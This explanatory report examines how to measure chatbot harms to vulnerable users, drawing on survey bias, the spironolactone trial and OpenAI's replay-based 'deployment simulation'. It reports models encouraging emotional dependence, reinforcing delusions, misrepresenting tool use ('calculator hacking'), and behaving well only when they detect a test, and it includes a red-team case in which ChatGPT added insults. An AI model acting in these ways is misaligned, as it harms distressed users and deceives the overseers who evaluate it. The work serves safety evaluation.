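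Recruiting more testers of the same kind would not help. If a million people joined and affected people still did so at a quarter of the average rate, the middle term would fall to about 35, but the correlation would strengthen to −0.0008 and the test would still miss three quarters of the harm. Either group would estimate the rate about as accurately as a random sample of 1,200 users who all took part.

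Bias has reduced the effective sample size of real surveys even more. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey before the 2016 election. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400. Bradley and colleagues calculated that by April 2021 the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its margin of error, which doesn't account for bias, was tiny. Meng warned that more data can make people more confident in a wrong result.

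The correlation can also change even if each person remains as likely to respond as before. Early in 2021, vaccination depended largely on eligibility, and the errors were only a few percentage points. Later it depended more on personal choice, which Bradley and colleagues point out could have strengthened the link between being vaccinated and answering the survey. Similarly, testers who gave a fair picture of one version of a chatbot could give a poor picture of the next if the new version harms a different kind of person.

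Nobody can calculate the correlation from the testers alone, because it depends on the people who didn't join. Pollsters can work it out after an election. A company could do so for something it already knows about all its users, such as how many showed signs of distress in the month before the test. It could also compare the rate of harm after a version's general release with the rate among testers, and use the difference to judge the next test. That would be a rough guide at best, but it would be based on the company's own volunteers.

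### Testers who say they are vulnerable

Meng's formula also assumes that the recorded answers are true. A company might ask its testers whether they are lonely or have had a mental illness, instead of inferring it from their conversations, but in online polls that anyone can join, questions about rare characteristics get many false answers.

The polling organisation Pew Research Center has studied what it calls bogus respondents, who rush through surveys to collect the reward. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) describes an opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of people who said they were Hispanic claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is close to zero for both groups. The article also examines another organisation's opt-in poll, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth.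 When Pew put the same question to a panel recruited by random sampling, 3% agreed.

Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways to remove bogus respondents from a sample of 11,114. In the full sample, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 6% claimed to use a social network that does not exist, and 18% said yes to at least one of four such trap questions.

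Bogus respondents distort estimates less when a question divides the public. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) on the future of polling notes that opt-in polls can give similar results to random-sample polls on presidential approval, but go wrong on rare behaviours. If 2% of people say yes to everything, a true figure of 50% hardly changes, but a true figure of 0.15% comes out more than ten times too high.

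Suppose 15 of 10,000 testers are vulnerable and 2% of the others falsely say that they are. The company would have about 215 people in its vulnerable group, but only 7% of them would actually be vulnerable. If the new version harmed five of the 15 and nobody else, the company would measure a 2.3% rate of harm among vulnerable testers, when the true rate was 33%.

Early-access volunteers may be more honest than people who answer surveys for money, because they usually want to use the product. But they could also lie to get access. Some would claim to be vulnerable if a company reserved places for vulnerable users, and some would hide their distress if it turned distressed people away. The company would do better to admit people before asking about vulnerability or distress, and to tell them that their answers will not affect their access.

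Trap questions worked fairly well in Mercer's study. Before any screening, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least ten of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions, and removing everyone who had failed a trap question cut this to 1%. In a chatbot test, however, the same filter might remove some of the people the company most needs to hear from, such as someone with a delusion who sincerely says they have been to space.

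Asking for proof could also backfire. Mercer tried keeping only respondents who gave a name and address matching a voter register. This discarded 64% of the sample and made the remaining answers worse, because most people who refused to give their details were genuine. A company that demanded evidence of a diagnosis would probably drive away many people who have one. It could instead compare what testers say about themselves with how they had used the chatbot, without excluding anyone whose answers looked odd.

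False answers can also make a poor sample look like a good one. Mercer's survey, taken just after the 2024 presidential election, showed Trump and Kamala Harris tied on 48% before screening, close to the real result. Removing people who had failed trap questions gave Harris a three-point lead. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, but bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had hidden this. In the same way, if a group of 10,000 testers included four genuinely vulnerable people and 11 who falsely claimed to be, they would together make up 0.15% of the group, the share that a representative group should have.

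## Spironolactone, a heart drug whose harms grew after its trial

Taking part in a drug trial can make the drug safer for the participants, because doctors watch them closely and step in when something goes wrong. A trial's results can therefore be accurate for its participants while the same drug harms other patients. This happened with spironolactone, an old and inexpensive drug that doctors began to prescribe much more often for heart failure in 1999.

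Spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, known as hyperkalaemia, can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. The danger is greatest for people whose kidneys work poorly and for those who also take an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart drug that raises potassium too. Doctors knew this before the trial and, according to *Spironolactone for heart failure* (Venn, 1999), had rarely used spironolactone for heart failure, partly because they feared that combining it with an ACE inhibitor would cause dangerous hyperkalaemia.

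### What the trial found

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES) tested spironolactone in people with severe heart failure, nearly all of whom also took an ACE inhibitor. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues (1999) reported the results in *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality*. The investigators randomly assigned 822 patients to take 25 mg of spironolactone a day and 841 to take a placebo. Over an average of two years, 46% of the placebo group died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group, or about one fewer death for every nine patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early because the benefit was already clear.

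Serious hyperkalaemia was rare in the trial. *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction*, a review of problems in treating heart failure, reports it in ten people (1%) on placebo and 14 (2%) on spironolactone, a difference that chance could explain. Venn concluded that concerns about dangerous hyperkalaemia "appear to be unfounded".

That was a fair reading of what had happened to the participants, but the investigators had taken care to keep hyperkalaemia rare. Pfizer's *14.1 Heart Failure*, part of the drug's official label, lists their precautions. They excluded anyone with more than 5.0 millimoles of potassium per litre of blood, or more than 2.5 mg per decilitre of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. They tested participants' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year and every six months after that. They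 halved the dose for people who could not tolerate it, and could double it after eight weeks for those who tolerated it well. The average dose at the end of the trial was only 26 mg.

Spironolactone raised the participants' potassium. Vardeny, Claggett and colleagues (2014), in *Incidence, predictors, and outcomes related to hypo- and hyperkalemia*, reanalysed the RALES data and found that after one month the average was 4.54 millimoles per litre with spironolactone and 4.28 with the placebo. The increase was harmless for most people who started at a safe level and had regular blood tests, but it suggested a danger to patients who started higher or whose doctors did not test them.

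### Ontario after the trial

In *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) linked prescriptions to hospital records for more than 1.3 million people aged 66 or over in Ontario, Canada. Among those who took an ACE inhibitor and had recently been in hospital with heart failure, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001. Over the same period, hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and deaths associated with it rose from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000.

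Juurlink and colleagues ran a time-series study, which compares what happened after an event with what earlier trends would have predicted. They estimated 560 additional admissions for hyperkalaemia in 2001 (95% interval 285 to 754) and 73 additional deaths in hospital (27 to 120).

A time series has no randomly assigned comparison group, so something else that changed in late 1999 could have caused the increase, but the timing makes this unlikely. *Appliquer les données de la science dans la pratique est parfois délicat*, a commentary from the French college of teachers of general practice (CNGE), notes that all three rates were stable from 1994 to 1999 and rose within about three months of the trial's publication. Admissions also increased by about the same factor as prescriptions.

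Spironolactone may still have been saving lives, even though Juurlink and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths from all causes. If each prescription in their figures represents one patient, about 115 more patients in every 1,000 were taking the drug by 2001. If it saved one in nine of them over two years, as it had in the trial, there would have been about 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. A change of that size would be easy to miss among elderly people with heart failure, many of whom die within two years.

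### The reply from Scotland

Researchers in Tayside, a Scottish region with about 400,000 patients, believed their doctors managed the drug better than Ontario's. Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, tested this with the region's linked records. Among patients like those in the Ontario study, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 per 100 in early 1999 to 70.1 per 100 in late 2001, but the rate of potassium readings above 6 millimoles per litre fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100 patients.

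Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia also remained very rare, with three in the first quarter of 1995 and two in the last quarter of 2001. An increase like Ontario's would have raised the quarterly number from three to about 14.

Wei and colleagues thought the likely reason was careful monitoring. Between the first half of 1999 and the second half of 2001, the number of patients taking spironolactone rose from 1,018 to 2,067, and the number of potassium tests on such patients rose from 5,246 to 10,534. Patients had an average of about five tests every six months, both before and after the increase. RALES participants had about four in their first six months and fewer later. Testing in Tayside may have varied widely between patients, since a patient in hospital might have a test every day. But mild hyperkalaemia became more common while severe hyperkalaemia did not, as one would expect if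 doctors were catching the problem early. Of the 578 patients on spironolactone whose potassium exceeded 6 between 1995 and 2001, 78% stopped taking the drug.

Tayside avoided trouble even though its doctors did not always follow the trial's other precautions. About a quarter of their heart failure patients took more than the RALES maximum of 50 mg a day. Among the heart failure patients who developed severe hyperkalaemia, 76% had previously had creatinine levels above roughly the trial's entry limit. This makes monitoring a more convincing explanation but does not prove it. Wei and colleagues studied a single region and did not adjust for other risk factors, and the region's patients and doctors may have differed from Ontario's in unrecorded ways.

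British patients were also at risk. *Spironolactone and renin angiotensin system drugs in heart failure*, a safety notice on the UK government's website, describes a patient with heart failure, diabetes and chronic kidney failure who died of hyperkalaemia while taking spironolactone and several other medicines.

### Different patients, different treatment and less supervision

There are three main explanations for why spironolactone did more harm in Ontario than in the RALES trial. One is that Ontario's doctors gave it to different patients. According to CNGE, these patients were 78 years old on average, 13 years older than the trial's participants, and 40% had diabetes, compared with 22% in the trial. *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients* (Ko, Juurlink and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,502 people who left Ontario hospitals with a prescription for the drug.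 In 18% of them, potassium had already exceeded 5 millimoles per litre during their stay.

Patients also received different treatment. Ko and colleagues found that 23% of these people went home with potassium supplements, although spironolactone raises potassium by itself. According to CNGE, 15% of the patients in Juurlink's study took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which add to the danger. The medical magazine Pulse reported on a later study of older people in Ontario who took spironolactone. Their risk of hospital admission with hyperkalaemia was 12 times higher in the two weeks after a prescription for the antibiotic co-trimoxazole.

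Finally, ordinary patients often had less supervision. In a study summarised by HCPLive (2006), only two thirds of patients on spironolactone had their potassium and creatinine tested. *Management of hyperkalemia during treatment with mineralocorticoid receptor blockers*, a review of drugs that act like spironolactone, cites a study of people with diabetes taking such drugs or ACE inhibitors. Those whose potassium was tested regularly had about half the rate of harm from hyperkalaemia. Doctors who order regular tests may be more careful in other ways too, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

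*Inappropriate Use of Spironolactone in Heart Failure* (2003) summarises an American study by Bozkurt and colleagues that found all three problems. The study followed patients for a year after they started the drug. Only about 26% had records showing that they met the trial's criteria. The average dose was higher than in RALES, and fewer than 40% of patients had adequate follow-up. Hyperkalaemia developed in 24% of the patients, and 3% needed a temporary pacemaker. These figures don't show how much each problem contributed to the harm.

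### What reweighting could have corrected

Suppose somebody had reweighted the trial's participants to resemble ordinary patients before doctors started prescribing spironolactone widely. The table shows an invented example, in which "harmed" means the drug causes serious hyperkalaemia.

| Kidney function | Share of trial participants | Share of ordinary patients | Harmed under trial conditions | Harmed under ordinary conditions |
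|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Reduced | 10% | 30% | 3% | 6% |
| Poor | None | 20% | Unknown | 20% |

The drug harms 0.75% of the trial's participants (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 3%). Reweighting them to match ordinary patients with good or reduced kidney function raises the estimate to 1.4%. This corrects for the trial having too few people with reduced function, but the transport formula can't correct the estimate any further.

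The true rate of harm among those same patients is 2.9%, because they take riskier combinations of medicines and have fewer blood tests. No set of weights could reveal this, because every participant was under the trial's conditions, and counting someone five times doesn't show what would have happened to them without blood tests.

Among all ordinary patients, the drug harms 6.3%. Most of those harmed have poor kidney function, a group for which the trial provides no estimate because positivity fails. The real trial, RALES, had a similar gap. It enrolled only people whose hearts pumped weakly, whereas CNGE reports that most of the Ontario patients had diastolic heart failure, in which the heart fills poorly.

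Reweighting can correct only part of the problem, and only if researchers measure the right trait. Romero-González, Bover and colleagues (2022) warn in *The “FIFTY SHADOWS” of the RALES Trial* that some people's kidneys filter poorly although their creatinine looks normal. In Ontario, Ko and colleagues found that 8% of patients had creatinine above the trial's limit, but about 17% were in the two most severe stages of kidney disease. Weighting by creatinine would have treated many of these people as healthier than they were.

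Researchers could weight by other medicines, as they would by any other trait, provided that enough participants took the same combinations. Supervision is harder to adjust for, because the investigators gave everyone the same schedule of tests. To estimate the effect of supervision from the trial, they would have had to assign some participants to fewer tests, which would have been difficult to justify when they knew the danger.

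### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

RALES participants consented, as early-access volunteers do, but doctors also screened them against written criteria. Anyone who read those criteria could see that the trial excluded people with poor kidney function. A company that opens a test to volunteers has no such description of the people who don't sign up.

Doctors also knew to watch for high potassium in patients taking spironolactone, and a blood test could detect a rise before they felt anything. No comparable test exists for a growing delusion or gradual withdrawal from friends.

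Even a known marker helps only if somebody measures it. Romero-González and colleagues raise this problem with a trial of a potassium-rich salt substitute among 20,995 adults in rural China. The substitute reduced strokes and caused no clear increase in serious harm from hyperkalaemia. But the researchers had excluded people with serious kidney disease and did not measure potassium repeatedly, so Romero-González and colleagues caution against assuming the substitute is safe for people with undiagnosed kidney disease.

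Ontario's linked records let researchers count the harm afterwards. KevinMD's *Hyperkalemia from the RALES study* (2004) quotes an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study and called for more such records and formal monitoring of drugs already in use. The editorial also urged researchers to exclude as few patients from trials as possible, and doctors to learn how a trial had used a drug before prescribing it. An AI company can study its users' conversations but ordinarily has no hospital records to link them to.

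### Testing a chatbot and living with one

As with spironolactone, the conditions in which people use a chatbot can affect how much harm it does. Early-access testers know they are testing something, do so for a short time, and can contact the company's staff. If the chatbot tells one of them that he has made a historic discovery, he may well see this as a fault and report it. After release, the same man might use the chatbot alone every night for months, with no end date and nobody expecting a report. Reweighting can make the testers resemble other users in age, loneliness or past distress, but it can't change the fact that they know they are testing.

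Questions meant only to measure harm may also prevent some of it. Someone who answers a survey every week, as participants in the MIT trial of ChatGPT did, may notice that they are using the chatbot too much and cut back, much as a doctor lowers the dose after seeing a high potassium reading. Nobody knows whether this happened in that trial, and any effect may have been small.

A company could investigate by randomly splitting its volunteers into two groups and studying both groups' conversations. The first would have regular questionnaires and contact with staff, while the second would agree to use the new version for several months without either. If the second group fared worse, the company would know that its usual tests made the model look safer than it was. The company would still have to step in if somebody was in danger, so even the second group would have more protection than most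 people who use the model after its release.

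## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A company can also find out how a new model would treat distressed users without giving them access to it. The company takes past conversations with the current model, has the new model write a reply, and checks whether that reply is harmful. Nobody has to volunteer. Users don't see the new replies, so even a dangerous model doesn't harm them during the test.

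OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and described it publicly in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which reason before they answer.

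### How a simulation works

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
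4. Another AI model grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, of which there were 20 in this study. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user told ChatGPT that a song on the radio contained a message for her, and the old model gently suggested that it was a coincidence. The simulation replaces that answer with one from the new model. If the new model agrees with her, the grader counts one case.

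Replaying past conversations addresses several weaknesses of other tests. Vulnerable users don't have to sign up for anything, so they appear in the sample about as often as in the traffic it comes from. Replaying could also expose a model that behaves badly with only a few users, as the one in the therapy-talk experiment did. If those users sent 2% of all messages, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain about 4,000 from them.

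Models are also less likely to detect that the simulation is a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of examples from conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would therefore be more likely to show its usual behaviour in the simulation.

The list of 20 faults, however, covers reinforcing delusions and encouraging dependence but not ordinary sycophancy. A model that praised every bad business plan would not be marked as faulty for that alone. OpenAI could add a grader for flattery, and would need one to catch another update like the one in April 2025.

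### Predicting which faults would become more common

OpenAI emphasised the result for large changes, where a fault's frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 such cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven (54%).

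Three of the existing test's six failures concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation still did better, but by a smaller margin. It was right in nine of the remaining ten cases, and the existing test was right in seven.

None of the 13 cases involved emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm. The existing test had no comparable scores for the first two, and the rate of self-harm violations never changed enough to count. The 92% figure is therefore not direct evidence about the harms that matter most to vulnerable users. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

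A company may also want to know how common each fault will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies might be forecast at 15 or 6.7. A few errors were far larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

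The researchers also compared the simulation with a much cheaper method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. They scored both methods by how surprising the real results were under each forecast. If the forecast rate is *p*, and *K* of *N* real replies are bad, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did not beat the old model's rates overall.

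This average depends mostly on common faults. The simulation did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm hardly affected the average.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation did better than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories with large changes. But a company doesn't know before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change will inevitably do badly in a comparison limited to those that did.

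To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. In April they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts to replace the first set, and nobody on the team looked at the real results until the day after that. They later corrected a copying error that had made the simulation look better against the old rates.

### Forecasts for the harms closest to vulnerable users

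The table shows the results for the three most relevant categories, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | What counts as a bad reply | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Encourages harmful dependence or exclusivity, or manipulates the user | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | Echoes, reinforces or escalates delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
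| Self-harm | Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.2's rate was a better guide than the simulation in all three categories. For emotional reliance and mental health, this was true even though the rate changed a lot. The only other category where this happened was calculator hacking.

The error on emotional reliance is the most serious. The simulation predicted that replies encouraging dependence would become slightly rarer, but they became two and a half times as common. OpenAI had published an earlier version of this forecast in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) when it released the model. Those figures imply a fall from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000 for emotional reliance, and from 5.4 to 2.7 for mental health. The company took its forecasts as a further sign that very significant increases in bad behaviour were unlikely. It also expected the true rates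 to be lower than the forecasts, which left out its other safeguards.

In a second test, which used long conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.4 complied with OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in 98.5% of its replies, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2. Like the first test, this suggested an improvement, but the actual change was in the opposite direction.

Chance could explain the errors on mental health and self-harm. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, its mental health forecast was based on about six bad replies. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, a sample that size would contain about ten on average, and six or fewer about one time in nine. Chance can't explain the error on emotional reliance, where the simulation would have found about 21 bad replies instead of the expected 64.

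### Why the forecast for emotional reliance was wrong

Williams and colleagues don't give a specific cause for this error, but they separate two general sources. Users may write different things to the new model than they wrote to the old one, and the simulation may not reproduce the conditions of the real product. To tell these apart, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the difference in conditions.

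The conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without them, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was wrong by a factor of three, so a change in what users wrote can't fully explain that error. The researchers suspect the main problem with the conditions was that the simulated replies were generated with different software from what ChatGPT's users get. They say they have since fixed this.

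A change in what users wrote could still have contributed. Suppose people confide in the old model in 1% of their messages, and the new model encourages dependence in 1% of its replies to such messages. A replay of old conversations would predict 10 bad replies per 100,000. If people confide in the new model twice as often because they find it more sympathetic, the real rate will be 20 per 100,000, even though the model responds to each message just as the replay predicted. We don't know whether this happened with GPT-5.4.

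The graders can also make mistakes. The same graders judged the simulated and the real replies, so a grader that was consistently too strict or too lenient would skew both sets of results. The true rates could then be higher or lower than 32.1 or 5.2 without the forecast appearing wrong.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. For its next forecasts, it compared simulations of the new and old models, so that problems with the simulation conditions would affect both and largely cancel out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that bad replies on mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considered only this and one other change in disallowed content statistically significant, by a lenient standard that did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

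The 0.03% is about six times GPT-5.4's rate of 5.2 per 100,000. Changes in how OpenAI measured the rate may explain part of the difference, but part may be real, because GPT-5.5 also did much worse than GPT-5.4 on mental health in conversations with simulated users. OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, though it promised to make this possible in future. Until it does, GPT-5.4 is the only model for which outsiders can compare a preregistered forecast with what happened.

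### Conversations that volunteers gave away

The researchers also tested whether self-selected data could replace OpenAI's own. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Much like early-access testers, these people were volunteers, but they shared their conversations and did not have to give opinions.

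Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, saw little reason to expect this to work. People who agree to publish their chats may leave out sensitive subjects, and the conversations were short and two to three years old. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Forecasts from WildChat conversations were still fairly good. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better on a given fault, compared with 50% for guessing.

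Sheahan and Carroll state the same result more loosely, as an average error of "roughly 3x". Some of their other figures are higher because they included two more models, o3 and GPT-5. For example, they report an average error of 3.6 times for faults such as lying about tools, while the paper reports 2.5 times.

Some errors were much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the real rate were 5 per 100,000, a forecast in that range could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 55 per 100,000. Errors were largest for faults involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly covers. Emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm arise in ordinary conversation, where the forecasts were more accurate.

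But 100,000 conversations are too few to measure the rarest of these harms well. At GPT-5.4's real rate for mental health, even a perfectly representative sample of that size would contain about five bad replies, and could easily contain two or nine.

### Why self-selection does less damage here

WildChat succeeded where the Facebook vaccine survey failed because the two measured different things. The survey measured whether the people who answered were vaccinated, and vaccinated people were more likely to answer. A replay measures how the model responds to a given text. If a volunteer and a non-volunteer have written exactly the same conversation, and the model has no other information about them, it will treat them alike.

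Replaying conversations makes it much easier to satisfy the transport formula's assumption that people with the same recorded traits respond alike. The whole conversation can serve as the recorded trait, and the user's unrecorded resilience can't change the new model's reply to it. If the reply also depends on information from outside the conversation, such as stored memories, the simulation would have to reproduce that information.

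The mix of conversations can still be unrepresentative, though reweighting could correct some of that. If 2% of WildChat conversations concerned relationships, compared with 6% of ChatGPT's, an evaluator could count each of them three times. But reweighting can't make up for kinds of conversation that are missing from WildChat entirely, which is a violation of positivity. If nobody in WildChat spent 50 messages developing a theory about secret codes, reweighting can't reveal how the new model would respond to the next message in such a conversation.

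The result is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see a company's private data, because messages from WildChat's users made it possible to predict how often later models would give bad replies. It is much less encouraging about using early-access volunteers to study harm. The people who wrote the messages never saw the later models' replies, so the replay could not show how bad replies would affect anyone.

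### Conversations missing from OpenAI's own sample

OpenAI's sample of real traffic is also selective. It includes only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone about to write something shameful may well open a Temporary Chat first, or have already refused to share their data. The sample would also miss conversations in which someone uploads screenshots of a partner's messages to ask whether the partner is lying. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI excluded all multi-modal conversations, which may leave out spoken ones, where emotional cues have been more common.

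Checking the forecast after release does not reveal this problem, because the real conversations used for the check pass through the same filters. A forecast that is accurate for people who share their data could still be badly wrong for everyone else.

The study was also limited to Thinking models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes an August update, tests safety at the lowest reasoning settings because these account for the vast majority of use. Many lonely or distressed people probably talk to ChatGPT's default models, and the accuracy of the forecasts for those models has not been published.

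Even a complete sample would not show which users are harmed. OpenAI removes names and account identifiers before it replays conversations, which protects users but prevents anyone from linking a person's conversations. A rate of 32.1 bad replies per 100,000 could mean that many people each received one, or that a few people received many. The rate also combines adults and minors. OpenAI's August update introduced separate tests for users under 18, but these use deliberately difficult examples and don't estimate how often teenagers receive harmful replies.

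### Very rare failures

A replay can find a fault only if the fault appears in the sample. In its experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If 1.2 billion people each received ten replies a week, a fault at that rate would appear in 60,000 replies a week.

An audit needs more than one case to find an unfamiliar fault. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, this assumption let them rule out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000. There is little evidence that the audit is that sensitive. The only new fault known to have appeared in ChatGPT during the period was calculator hacking. The audit would have found it before release, but it was fairly common and very different from a user gradually becoming delusional.

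Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a model is likely to fail, then correcting for this with weights. This approach would work well for studying harms to vulnerable users. Suppose a detector flags one conversation in 1,000 as showing distress, and the new model replies badly in 2% of these. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would include about 200 flagged ones and four bad replies to them. If the company instead sampled 20,000 flagged conversations and 180,000 others, it would expect 400 bad replies to the flagged ones, enough to study closely. Weighting each flagged conversation by 1/100 would restore the right average.

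A company could find past conversations with distressed people more easily than an early-access programme could recruit such people, and replaying those conversations wouldn't expose them to the unreleased model. But the company would again have to search private conversations for signs of distress.

### One reply and several months of conversation

The simulation replaces a single reply and stops, so the user's earlier messages are still responses to the old model. If the old model kept telling a man to call his sister, he may already have called her by the time the new model replies. If the new model were more possessive, it might have talked him out of calling 20 messages earlier, and the sample would not include the conversation that followed.

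In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, so leaving out the extra turns may matter little for most of the faults they tracked. It could matter more for dependence, which grows through repetition. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer thezvi noted that OpenAI's tests of mental health and emotional reliance check only whether the model broke its policy. A model could tell someone every evening for six months that it enjoys their company without any single reply breaking a rule.

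Some tests do follow longer conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined ChatGPT-5 and GPT-4o in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, with two research assistants grading the replies. It found that behaviour completely reversed when the researchers retested the same developer version of a model two months later. A forecast may therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues likewise found that the rate of a fault often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this.

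Longer tests don't always match what happens with real users either. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol handled self-harm worse than its predecessor in conversations with simulated users. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

Early-access volunteers could supply conversations that the new model has shaped from the beginning, which a replay can't. They might even have detected the rise in emotional reliance with GPT-5.4. By the usual formula for comparing two versions, detecting an increase from 12.6 to 32.1 bad replies per 100,000 takes about 92,000 replies from each version, or 4,600 volunteers per version if each received 20 replies. The actual number of volunteers needed would be higher, because replies to the same person tend to be alike.

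Asking early-access volunteers about emotional reliance would work only if they confided in the chatbot about as often as other users do. Before the test, a company could check this by replaying the volunteers' past conversations through the new model, with their permission, and comparing the rate of bad replies with the rate for a random sample of all users' conversations. If the volunteers' rate were much lower, they would be the wrong people to ask.

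## Recruiting affected people, clinicians and simulated patients for tests

If a company's volunteers are the wrong people to ask about a harm, it can recruit people the harm is likely to affect, ask clinicians to judge the model's replies, or have another model play a patient.

### Graduates who tested chatbots for a stereotype about themselves

South Koreans who attended universities outside the Seoul area face a stereotype that they are less able than other graduates. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 such people through two Korean online communities for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce discriminatory remarks.

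Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. Many drew on their own experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The participant asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about the tutor to a friend. ChatGPT added insults that were not in the prompt, such as that the tutor looked shabby. Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might have accepted, such as calm descriptions of discrimination that treated it as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by themselves.

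The study had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show which faults only the affected people would have found. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. This suggests that group members judge replies differently, but it doesn't show that they are better at provoking bad ones.

The work also sharply increased participants' distress and negative feelings. They became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group's standing, though their individual self-esteem did not clearly change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One said of the chatbot's remarks that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Yet 14 wanted more time, and most were willing to take part again. The researchers did not follow participants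 over time, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

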